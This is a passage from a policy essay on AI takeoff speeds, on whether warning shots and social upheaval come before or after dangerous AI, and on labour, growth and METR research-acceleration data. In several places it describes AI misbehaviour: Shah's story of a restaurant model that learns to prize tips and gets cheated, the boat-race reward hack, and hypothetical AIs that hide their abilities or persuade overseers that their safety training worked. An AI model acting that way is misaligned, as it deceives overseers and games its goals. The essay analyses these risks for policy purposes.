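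Part of that work is to make commitments early. If a company announces which test result would make it pause before it knows whose model will produce that result, it will find the result harder to explain away. Preparation can also backfire, because people who believe the risk is very high have a motive to make ambiguous evidence sound worse than it is. If they were caught exaggerating, the next warning would be less credible.

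By the autumn of 2026, a shock might have helped advance at least two existing proposals. In their introduction to an interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A, a proposal from Kokotajlo's team to replace the race to superintelligence with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for common measurements, shared protocols for reporting incidents, and complementary national and international standards. It also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals.

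Kingdon's account gives no reason to expect the safer proposal to win. Cheap and familiar ideas have the advantage, and incident reporting is much easier to pass than a ten-year slowdown. Incident reports might help governments recognise later warnings sooner, but they would not by themselves move the point of no return.

### A cash register that gives away food

In 2020 Kokotajlo asked for concrete examples of the warnings that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expected. Kokotajlo kept imagining AIs that were either clever enough to hide their treachery or too stupid to be treacherous. Shah replied with a story about an invented company, Opensoft, that adapts a language model to take orders and payments in restaurants.

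The machine asks a customer, "How are you today?" The customer says they have just broken up with a partner of ten years, and the machine responds sympathetically and gives them their meal free. Opensoft expects the model to learn from its losses, but two days later the trick still works and is costing millions of dollars. The company switches the system off and people go back to the tills.

Its engineers need a few months to find the cause. During training the model had no control over prices but some control over tips, so it learned to value tips a hundred times as much as other money. Customers who cheat it often feel guilty and leave a large tip, so being cheated often serves its goal. Safety researchers recognise a general problem, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The story spreads, at least among their colleagues at the leading companies.

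Kokotajlo answered that if this counted as a warning, there had already been several, such as the AI that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles collecting bonus points. Shah agreed that this example had influenced researchers, but he preferred to keep the term for failures with significant economic effects. Kokotajlo then restated Shah's view as the claim that companies, politicians and researchers might ignore a theory, and even a demonstration, but would listen once the damage ran into millions. He thought this was coherent but was unsure how likely it was.

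He doubted that, in a competitive race, a loss of millions somewhere would deter people from going ahead with systems they expected to be more profitable. He thought companies might choose a cheap patch over a proper solution. They might also wrongly conclude, for example, that the AI had erred because it was not smart enough, and build a smarter one. Or public reasoning might have decayed so far by then that it was too late anyway.

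Shah did not answer these points one by one, but some of his replies bear on them. Kokotajlo had worried that a few months was a long time to spend on an investigation. Shah replied that his example involved a weak system, at a time when the US economy might be growing by 4% a year, so a few months would still be short. He added that warnings could also come later, when everything was moving faster, and that companies would have adapted to the pace by then. He admitted he could not tell a concrete story about that period.

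Another participant asked what a company would do if an alarm went off while it was training a promising new model. Shah answered that staff would turn the model off, because they would remember how a company he called Amabook had lost a billion dollars to an AI that embezzled from it. This was the closest he came to answering the doubt about competitors. His answer depends on one company learning from another's loss and giving that lesson more weight than the profit.

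If people objected that we can learn nothing about the real danger from a failure at a cash register, his answer would depend on which danger they meant. That danger might be unlikely, it might appear before superintelligence, or it might have an earlier version from which researchers could work out the rest.

Kokotajlo then reversed the argument with a hypothetical in which Opensoft builds a far more powerful model and MIRI warns that it may be deceiving its makers. The company replies that progress is gradual and no such failure has appeared in weaker systems, so any problem will be mild, and it releases the model. Shah thought this quite likely and said he would probably make similar arguments himself, though he would also look at MIRI's reasons. So people who expect warnings may treat the lack of one as a reason to go ahead, which is a mistake when the danger gives no warning.

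The events of 2026 partly support both positions. OpenAI's slowdown of 18 August, which Heath (2026) described in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* as a pause in frontier training, shows that a real failure changed behaviour after years of theory had not. Yet 16 days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models that week. OpenAI had presumably trained Astra before the pause, so the launch was consistent with its commitment, but it suggests that Kokotajlo was right to ask about competitors.

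### Yudkowsky's objection from Covid

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano expected widespread alarm, and Yudkowsky replied that alarm need not produce the measures that worried people have in mind. He pointed to the missing vaccine factories and to the US Food and Drug Administration, which kept to its leisurely pace during the pandemic. He suspected that people enjoy imagining a Big Thing that proves them right and suddenly gets all their favourite policies considered.

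He added that he was commenting on Christiano's way of imagining the future and not on fast or slow takeoff as such, so his comment has limited bearing on this debate. If regulators are slow whatever happens, they will be slow in a fast takeoff too, and will have less time to act.

The evidence from Covid is also more mixed than Yudkowsky made it sound. In March 2020 governments closed schools and borders within weeks, and the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion. In December the United States authorised a vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, though earlier vaccines had usually taken years. Yudkowsky complained that designing a vaccine took a day and bureaucracy took the rest of the time. He had a point, but alarm had made the bureaucracy much faster than usual.

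Kingdon would have expected politicians to overlook many good ideas, because when they are in a hurry they choose among proposals that specialists have already made respectable. On this reading, Covid is a reason for specialists to do that work early. Some measures against dangerous AI also need fewer people to cooperate than a pandemic policy, which may require millions of people to change how they live. A pause in training requires a decision by a handful of companies, although those companies can lobby against it.

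None of this answers the main objection, which is about which actions people take in response. Alarm can shorten R for border closures and relief payments without shortening it for the measure that would have prevented the disaster. Anyone who hopes upheaval will help has to say which measure it would help with and who will have that measure ready.

### OpenAI's case for gradual deployment

The argument that a slow takeoff gives people valuable extra time can hold even if most of the concerns about upheaval are correct. Some people who expect a slow takeoff to bring mass unemployment and unrest still conclude that it is safer overall.

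OpenAI has for years argued for a gradual transition to AGI, or artificial general intelligence, by which it means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early version of the argument from February 2023, says a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It also lets them decide what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI added that planning without experience was very difficult, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

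The company did say it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms, including social and economic disruption and a faster and less safe AI race, came to outweigh the benefits. It did not say how it would measure them.

OpenAI's chief executive restated the strategy in April in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), writing that society has to contend with each level of AI ability in turn, and that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time". The release of GPT-6 Astra in September is an example. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that it was the company's first model to cross its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI initially limited it to businesses so that they could deal with their vulnerabilities. The phased release gave defenders a head start.

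Critics have doubted that OpenAI draws the right lessons. *How we think about safety and alignment* presents the company's caution over GPT-2 as the result of an outdated belief in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on that release, objected in 2025 that the deployment was already gradual, since the company released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who raised a concern, so that the company would act only on overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Recognizing a danger would then take longer, using up the time that gradual progress was supposed to provide.

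In 2023 OpenAI listed regulation among the things that a gradual transition leaves time for. But its *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, argues that almost all deployments of then-current AI should face minimal additional regulation. Light rules for weak systems may be sensible, but extra years are worth less if governments do not use the early ones to practise regulating.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* attributes to OpenAI the view that powerful AI should come soon as well as gradually. It tries to make the strongest case for that view, and reports finding the case stronger than expected. A common reason for wanting an early start is hardware. If the crucial discovery comes while chips are scarce, progress has to wait for factories to make more, whereas after decades of chip-making the discoverer could run it at once on an enormous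 stock of computers, and takeoff would be fast. Altman's April essay is in tension with this argument, since it describes OpenAI buying huge amounts of computing power and pushing to build data centres around the world.

OpenAI's position had shifted by 30 November 2026, when it published *People must remain in control of the future*. The company still calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but now wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold of ability. Downes calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems about right if the developer judges the safeguards, but too harsh if someone else does.

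On the same day, as Landymore reported, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. In 2023 OpenAI had mainly expected step-by-step releases to give society time, but by late 2026 both companies were talking about creating some of that time by waiting.

### Two months against twenty-four

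The inequality shows how much disorder the extra time could offset. Suppose a warning comes 2 months before the point of no return in a fast takeoff and 24 months before it in a slow one. In the fast takeoff, m is 1 because the world looks ordinary until near the end, so upheaval does not affect the response, while in the slow takeoff m can take any value.

| Response time in calm conditions (R) | Fast takeoff (L = 2 months) | Slow takeoff (L = 24 months) |
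|---|---|---|
| 1 month | In time | In time if m is below 24 |
| 3 months | Too late | In time if m is below 8 |
| 6 months | Too late | In time if m is below 4 |
| 12 months | Too late | In time if m is below 2 |
| 18 months | Too late | In time if m is below 1.33 |
| 30 months | Too late | In time if m is below 0.8 |

For people to respond in time in the fast takeoff but not in the slow one, R must be under 2 months and m × R must be at least 24 months, so m must exceed 12. Upheaval would have to turn a decision that takes six or seven weeks into one that takes about two years. It is hard to think of a disorder that would do this to a company that can pause its own training, or to a government with emergency powers, unless the company or government had stopped functioning.

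A much smaller delay would cancel the advantage of a slow takeoff. In the 18-month case, a delay of a third is enough to leave people no better off than in the fast takeoff, where they would be too late even without a delay.

Suppose someone has no idea how long the response would take and treats the six values in the table as equally likely. The response then comes in time in one case out of six in a fast takeoff, and in five out of six in a slow takeoff without upheaval. The slow takeoff's five cases fall to three if upheaval doubles the response time, two if it multiplies it by five, and one, the same as in the fast takeoff, if it multiplies it by ten. On these numbers, upheaval could destroy most of the benefit of a slow takeoff and still leave it no worse than a fast one.

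The sum leaves out several things, some of which favour a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff might give several warnings, while a fast one might give none, in which case L would be zero and no response would be quick enough. If upheaval cut the chance of an adequate response to any one warning from 40% to 15%, five independent warnings would give a 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, chance of at least one adequate response. In practice the warnings would not be independent, because the same distracted legislature would receive all five and might get used to them.

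Upheaval can also do great harm in its own right, which a comparison of response times leaves out. It can shorten the lead time, L, as well. The twelvefold margin is the ratio of the two lead times, so if frightened companies and governments race, leaving only 8 months between the warning and the point of no return, the margin falls from 12 to 4.

L can be much shorter than the takeoff. *Planning for AGI and beyond* predicted that even a transition that starts slowly would happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". If a takeoff lasts five years but the first warning that convinces anyone comes three months before the point of no return, L is 3 months and the margin is only 1.5 months. People would then live through nearly five years of upheaval and get only one more month of useful warning than in a fast takeoff.

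## Whether the upheaval comes before the danger

The arguments so far assume that AI will disrupt jobs, politics and security well before it can cause a catastrophe. If it does not, warnings will reach a society that is still fairly ordinary, and many of the arguments on both sides will no longer apply. Several writers who disagree about most other things expect little disruption before the danger arrives.

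### An economy that stays on trend

In 2021 Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until everyone fell dead within seconds. He thought that even abrupt inventions don't push the economy off its trend, and that only something as extreme as an AI building its own nanotechnology would.

Part of his reasoning was that an AI system can have little effect until its performance crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold had much of the technology of AlphaFold 2 but very little of its effect, because its predictions of protein shapes weren't good enough to replace other ways of finding them. AlphaFold 2's predictions were good enough to start replacing those methods.

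He also thought rules and habits would hold weak AI back. For example, a system that can drive a car changes nothing until officials allow it on the road. A more powerful system could get around the officials, but by then it would be too late to learn from it.

The threshold argument is stronger for single products than for the whole economy. Translation, coding and customer service might each have a threshold, but if AI crosses those thresholds in different years, the total effect could still build gradually. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that one of them matters far more than the rest.

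### Two separate delays

Kokotajlo reached a similar conclusion without needing a sudden leap. He treats faster growth and the point of no return as two effects of AI, each of which follows some set of abilities after some delay. Suppose AI that could speed up the world economy arrives at time t₁ and takes d₁ years to do it, while AI that could cause a point of no return arrives at t₂ and takes d₂ years. Growth picks up first only if

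t₁ + d₁ < t₂ + d₂.

For example, the economically useful AI might arrive in 2027 and take five years to spread, so that growth picks up in 2032. The dangerous AI might arrive in 2029 and lead to the point of no return a year later, in 2030. That would be two years before the growth, even though the useful AI arrived first.

Kokotajlo had several reasons to think the second delay might be shorter. Before AI can speed up the whole economy, companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, and the AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could still be the power behind a political faction. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, less time than some superior products need to take over a market.

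An AI might not have to conquer anything if it could persuade the people in charge that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Plenty of respected people would already be saying so, and Kokotajlo pointed out that the critics were a tiny group of researchers and bloggers when he wrote. Or rival governments might keep their best systems to themselves, so that the technology never reached the market.

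He thought the point of no return might come before the growth, at about the same time, or years after it. He argued that anyone who expects the two together has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match.

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. In 1700 world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and growth did not speed up much until around 1850. Yet by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Kokotajlo thinks people elsewhere had by then passed something like a point of no return, because changing the outcome would have been much harder for them in 1700 than in 1500.

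He warned against relying on the analogy, which supports a narrower claim than it first seems to. The conquest came before the growth but not before the upheaval. People in Mexico and Peru lived through epidemics, wars and the collapse of their governments, none of which registers as faster growth in world output. So output is a poor measure of upheaval as well as of danger.

One of Kokotajlo's own scenarios also separates upheaval from output growth. Weaker AI is so profitable that everyone is already alarmed, and there have been plenty of warning shots, but the world economy is still growing at 3% when the point of no return passes. Growth later goes to 300% without stopping at 30%. People in that world would experience the upheaval before the point of no return, even though output growth had not yet accelerated.

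### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the economy to stay fairly normal because people take a long time to adopt new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three stages: inventing a method, using it in products, and the much slower stage in which people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too, and to come especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

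On this view, institutions would have time to adapt, as they did to earlier technologies. The two are also sceptical about a sudden loss of control, so they expect neither early upheaval nor early danger. They and Yudkowsky make much the same prediction about next year's economic statistics, but they disagree about whether the obstacles that slow weak AI would also slow strong AI.

AI companies can skip most of those obstacles. A company that builds a better research assistant can use it the same day, without waiting for regulators to approve it or for customers to reorganize their work. AI could therefore spread slowly in hospitals but quickly in the laboratories that determine when dangerous systems arrive, which would delay the upheaval without delaying the danger by much.

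### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. In a capability takeoff, AI systems improve as they approach and pass human intelligence. In an impact takeoff, AI goes from significantly affecting the world to transforming it as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

To measure capability, he mainly counts the years between when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and when it could automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that adapting the AI and the workplace would be profitable, and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. A task counts even if nobody has yet automated it. To measure impact, he uses how long annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. He chose 5% as a sign that strange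 things were happening, because by his figures growth had not exceeded it in any year since 2006. He chose 20% as a rate at which he expected people to struggle to keep up.

AI's impact can grow more slowly or more quickly than its capability. It will grow much more slowly if regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of most workplaces and people remove those barriers over several decades. It will grow faster if more advanced AI is quicker to adopt. In Davidson's extreme case, which is close to what Yudkowsky expects, regulation prevents almost all economic effects of AI until a misaligned system suddenly takes power.

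Physical constraints also limit how much AI can change the economy. Thinking can't replace the materials needed to build a house, and in Davidson's growth model even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology stayed as they were. He warns that economic signs may appear long after AI has become dangerous.

He still thought it plausible, with a probability above 20%, that one doubling of world output would take less than an eighth as long as the doubling before it. The most recent doubling took 19 years. An eighth of that is a little under two and a half years, which means growth of about a third per year, with little in between to prepare anyone.

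Davidson thought impact takeoff was probably more important than capability takeoff, but his method was most reliable for capability, and his impact figures left out several possible delays. His estimate that takeoff would last about three years is therefore an estimate of how quickly AI would learn to do the work, not of how long people would have to live with the disruption.

Davidson's distinction between capability and impact also helps with a 2025 argument on an internet forum. One participant thought takeoff had already begun, because fairly general AI was making programmers and mathematicians more productive. Another replied that Christiano had expected weaker AI to change the world a great deal before very powerful AI emerged, and that this had clearly not happened. If takeoff had begun anyway, or was only a couple of years away, it was the kind Christiano would call fast. Both may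 have been right, since the first was talking about capability and the second about impact.

### Jobs and growth in 2026

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly do or help with, and compared employment across age groups.

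The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. It widened mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed those they had. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

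Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not attribute all of this to AI. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it persists when they leave out technology companies and computer jobs, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. The sample includes only firms that stayed in it throughout and has few very small ones, so it probably makes employment look somewhat healthier than it was.

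A different survey shows even less. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment among recent US graduates in June, July and August 2026, the months when it is usually highest. The rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who had stopped looking but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points, but that broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

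The two findings are compatible. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer may now sell insurance, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without making anyone unemployed. The government survey that Fairlie and Wu used is also much smaller than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest effect.

The evidence from other countries is similar. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but the Banque de France found in October 2026 that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. A Statistics Canada study reported in November found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

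Economic output also shows no sign of upheaval so far. At the start of 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3% that year, an ordinary rate and well below Davidson's 5%.

The AI companies' own revenue is the figure that looks least ordinary. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he could measure. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was becoming a larger share of the total.

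Revenue like that can quickly go from trivial to enormous. Davidson would call AI's economic impact significant once it added about $5 trillion a year to world output. Suppose that AI adds exactly what its customers pay for it, and that they now pay $100 billion a year. If revenue grew eightfold a year, AI would reach Davidson's threshold in a little under two years. If it grew 3.2-fold a year, that would take about three years and four months. No company has kept up eightfold growth at that size, so even the longer estimate may be too short.

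### Institutions with more to read

In another kind of upheaval, AI produces more material than institutions can check, and this would not show up in economic statistics. The clearest measured cases are in places that accept submissions from almost anyone.

In February 2023 Neil Clarke, the editor of the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, closed it to submissions after receiving around 500 machine-written stories in less than three weeks. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, wrote that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI-generated junk. Only about 5% of all reports identified a real flaw. His team was receiving two reports a week, but each could occupy three or four of its seven members for half an hour to several hours. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

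Courts have a similar problem. By November 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued more than 500 cases involving material that an AI had made up, such as citations to decisions that do not exist. His list counts errors that somebody caught, so it is little help in estimating how much longer the average case now takes.

These problems are real, but much less serious than the overloaded government that pessimists describe. Clarke reopened within weeks, and Stenberg's project could change its rules. A court can't stop accepting cases so easily. If AI made it cheap for millions of people to file lawsuits, benefit appeals or planning objections, the queue described earlier could suddenly grow. There is not yet good evidence that a surge like this has slowed a legislature or ministry when it needed to act on a warning.

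The overload most relevant to warnings may be among the people who test AI. In November 2026, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Recognising the danger, the first stage of a response, could therefore take longer even if every government office is running smoothly.

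### Faster research at one laboratory

AI research was speeding up while payrolls showed little disruption. The evidence for the speedup comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the estimate. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

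METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

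When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. It said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since then, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That guess matters a great deal, because an acceleration that comes from hiring and buying chips does not feed on itself in the same way. Applied to the 1.9 figure, it gives

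1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7,

so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Applied to the all-developer figure of 1.4, the same guess gives only about 1.3.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help.

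Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz points out that, judging by the public models alone, progress could have jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The acceleration is much clearer with Anthropic's unreleased models included, so someone watching only products and employment would have seen little of it.

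It also set off something close to a formal alarm. Anthropic's policies include an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had by then crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration". This was the kind of warning we would expect if the continuity argument is right, and it came while the labour market was close to normal.

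### The November forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, responded within a week. In 2025 it had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later raised that estimate to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed.

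After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated the same 1.7-fold speedup in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and judged it to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

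They used several methods, most of which simply extend a recent trend:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speedup from each gain in test scores | July or December 2027 |
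| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because much of the evidence comes from one company, and METR's estimate had the largest influence on the final forecasts. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates are all too early. Before November, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by then. The apparent speedup means that either the model or the measurement was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues mostly assume it was the model. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they acknowledged that there might be errors.

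However, most of the simple methods leave out further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research. If the true speedup is near 1.7, the dates they predict may be too late.

### Which order the evidence favours

The evidence on jobs and output suggests that the danger will come before the upheaval or at the same time. The gap in young people's employment widened by 4 percentage points in eleven months. At that rate it would be about 25% at the end of 2027, which would be hard on people leaving university but would leave most workers in their current jobs. The AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform human researchers by then. Mass unemployment would come first only if the labour market worsened much faster or the forecasts were wrong by years.

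The forecast dates for dangerous AI could easily be wrong by years, because they are projected from about a year of unusual data, whereas the payroll figures are measured. A superhuman AI researcher would also not be a point of no return in itself. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and that using an unsafe one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. Their argument is about what would follow, and someone like Narayanan or Kapoor would dispute most of it.

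AI disruption is further along in security than in employment. The hacks and outages of 2026 made AI a practical problem for governments, while office life changed little. Disruption in security and politics will therefore most likely arrive alongside the dangerous abilities, with economic disruption somewhat later. This roughly fits Kokotajlo's argument about delays, since attackers don't have to redesign a factory before they can use a new tool.

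The order of upheaval and danger determines what sort of society receives a serious warning. If the upheaval comes first, the earlier arguments about crowded agendas and policy windows apply in full. Officials would be tired and voters angry, but few people would need persuading that AI is powerful, and some agencies would have experience dealing with it.

If the danger comes before the upheaval, legislatures and agencies would be working about as well as usual, so m would be close to 1. But the warning would look like a technical finding about one company, no injured group would be pressing for action, and the best evidence might be confidential. If the point of no return came at the end of 2027, the lead time from METR's November assessment would be about 14 months. The 18-month response used in the earlier examples would then come four months late even without any upheaval. Some upheaval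 might help if it cut the response time by more than a fifth.

A company can act sooner. Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model 25 days after METR published its report, although the report may not have been the reason.

If the upheaval and the danger come together, people face both the short lead time and the crowded agenda. A legislature might be debating emergency help for laid-off accountants in the same month that it learns an AI has been hiding its abilities. Public alarm would be at its height, which could speed up a vote, but officials would have little time to check whether the measure was right. This seems to be the worst of the three cases for the quality of the response, though not always for its speed.

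### What to watch until the end of 2028

A few measurements would help to tell these orders apart. The thresholds below are rough, and no single one would settle the matter.

| Measurement | Late 2026 | If upheaval is coming first | If danger is coming first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment of young people in exposed jobs | 19% below pace | The gap spreads to experienced workers, and layoffs replace slower hiring | The gap widens slowly and stays among the young |
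| Unemployment among recent US graduates | No significant rise | It rises clearly compared with older graduates | It stays near its usual level |
| Growth in world output | About 3% | It passes 5% without a recovery from a slump | It stays near 3% |
| Anthropic's pace of progress compared with 2024–25 | About 1.9 times | It falls back towards 1.3 | It passes 3 |

If the first three rows move to the third column while the last row moves to the fourth, the upheaval and the danger are arriving together. If little has moved by the end of 2028, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument will look much more persuasive than it does now.

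Waiting times at courts, benefit offices and regulators belong on the list too. Governments already collect many of them, but somebody would have to separate delays caused by AI from those caused by tight budgets.

Evidence about upheaval will be much easier to get than evidence about danger. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) introduced a public dashboard that tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, so anyone can follow the first row. The last row depends on whether Anthropic gives METR access again and how much it lets METR publish. A single company's figures may also be misleading, as the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 suggests, so the same assessment at OpenAI and Google would be more useful than a second one at Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports having Congress subpoena the unredacted report.

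## What past shocks did to governments' ability to act

No government has yet faced a large upheaval caused by AI, but many have faced bank failures, runaway inflation and the loss of whole industries. Economists and political scientists have measured how those shocks affected elections, legislatures and reforms. Few measured how long governments took to respond, so their results are only indirect evidence about m, the factor by which upheaval lengthens or shortens response time.

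### Elections after banking crises

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. It examines the five years after a systemic banking crisis. In such a crisis, runs and heavy losses across a country's banks end in bankruptcies, forced mergers or state rescues.

In elections since 1950, governing parties averaged about 50% of the vote, but their share was 4.4 percentage points lower after such a crisis than in other years. The opposition gained 3.5 points, and on average one more party entered parliament. In the longer record since 1919, the far right's share rose by about 30% relative to its earlier level, while the far left made no comparable gain. Strikes, riots and demonstrations rose from about 1.2 a year to just under 3.

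A loss of four points can matter a great deal to a government with a narrow majority. A coalition with 54 of 100 seats can pass a bill even if three of its members rebel, but with 50 seats it needs opposition votes even if nobody rebels.

Most of these effects had faded ten years after the crisis, but a three-year takeoff would fall entirely within the period when governments are weakened. The effect on governments is also fairly recent, as banking crises before the Second World War did not clearly reduce the governing parties' vote.

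Support for governments barely changed after ordinary recessions. Funke and colleagues also looked at recessions that involved no banking crisis but were deeper than the average recession with one. Support rose after these deeper recessions and was up by about 9% of its starting level after three years, but the gain had disappeared two years later. The researchers suggest that voters excuse a government for a war, a natural disaster or a jump in oil prices, but see a banking crash as the avoidable result of bad policy and favouritism. Voters also resent paying to rescue banks.

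They did not test those explanations. Deep recessions without a banking crisis are also rare, so the estimates are rough, and the rise in the third year is significant only at the 10% level. The contrast is weaker for extremism than for support for governments. In data since 1950, the far right's estimated gain five years after one of these recessions is 29%, compared with 36% after a banking crisis, but the 29% estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from 36%.

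### Do weaker governments do less?

Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, found a similar loss of support using a list of crises in 70 countries and World Bank data on their legislatures. The government's share of the vote averaged 56%, and after a banking crisis it was more than six points lower than in the five years before. They counted whichever parties were in office after the crisis, including those that had just replaced the previous government, so voters were not only punishing the people in charge when the banks failed, and the new governments were weak too.

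They also checked whether weak governments passed fewer reforms. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had scored countries on seven kinds of financial policy, such as interest-rate controls, bank supervision and state ownership of banks, with total scores running from 0 to 21. The average change after a crisis ranged from −0.13 for banking crises to 0.78 for currency crises, both below the 1-point minimum for a reform.

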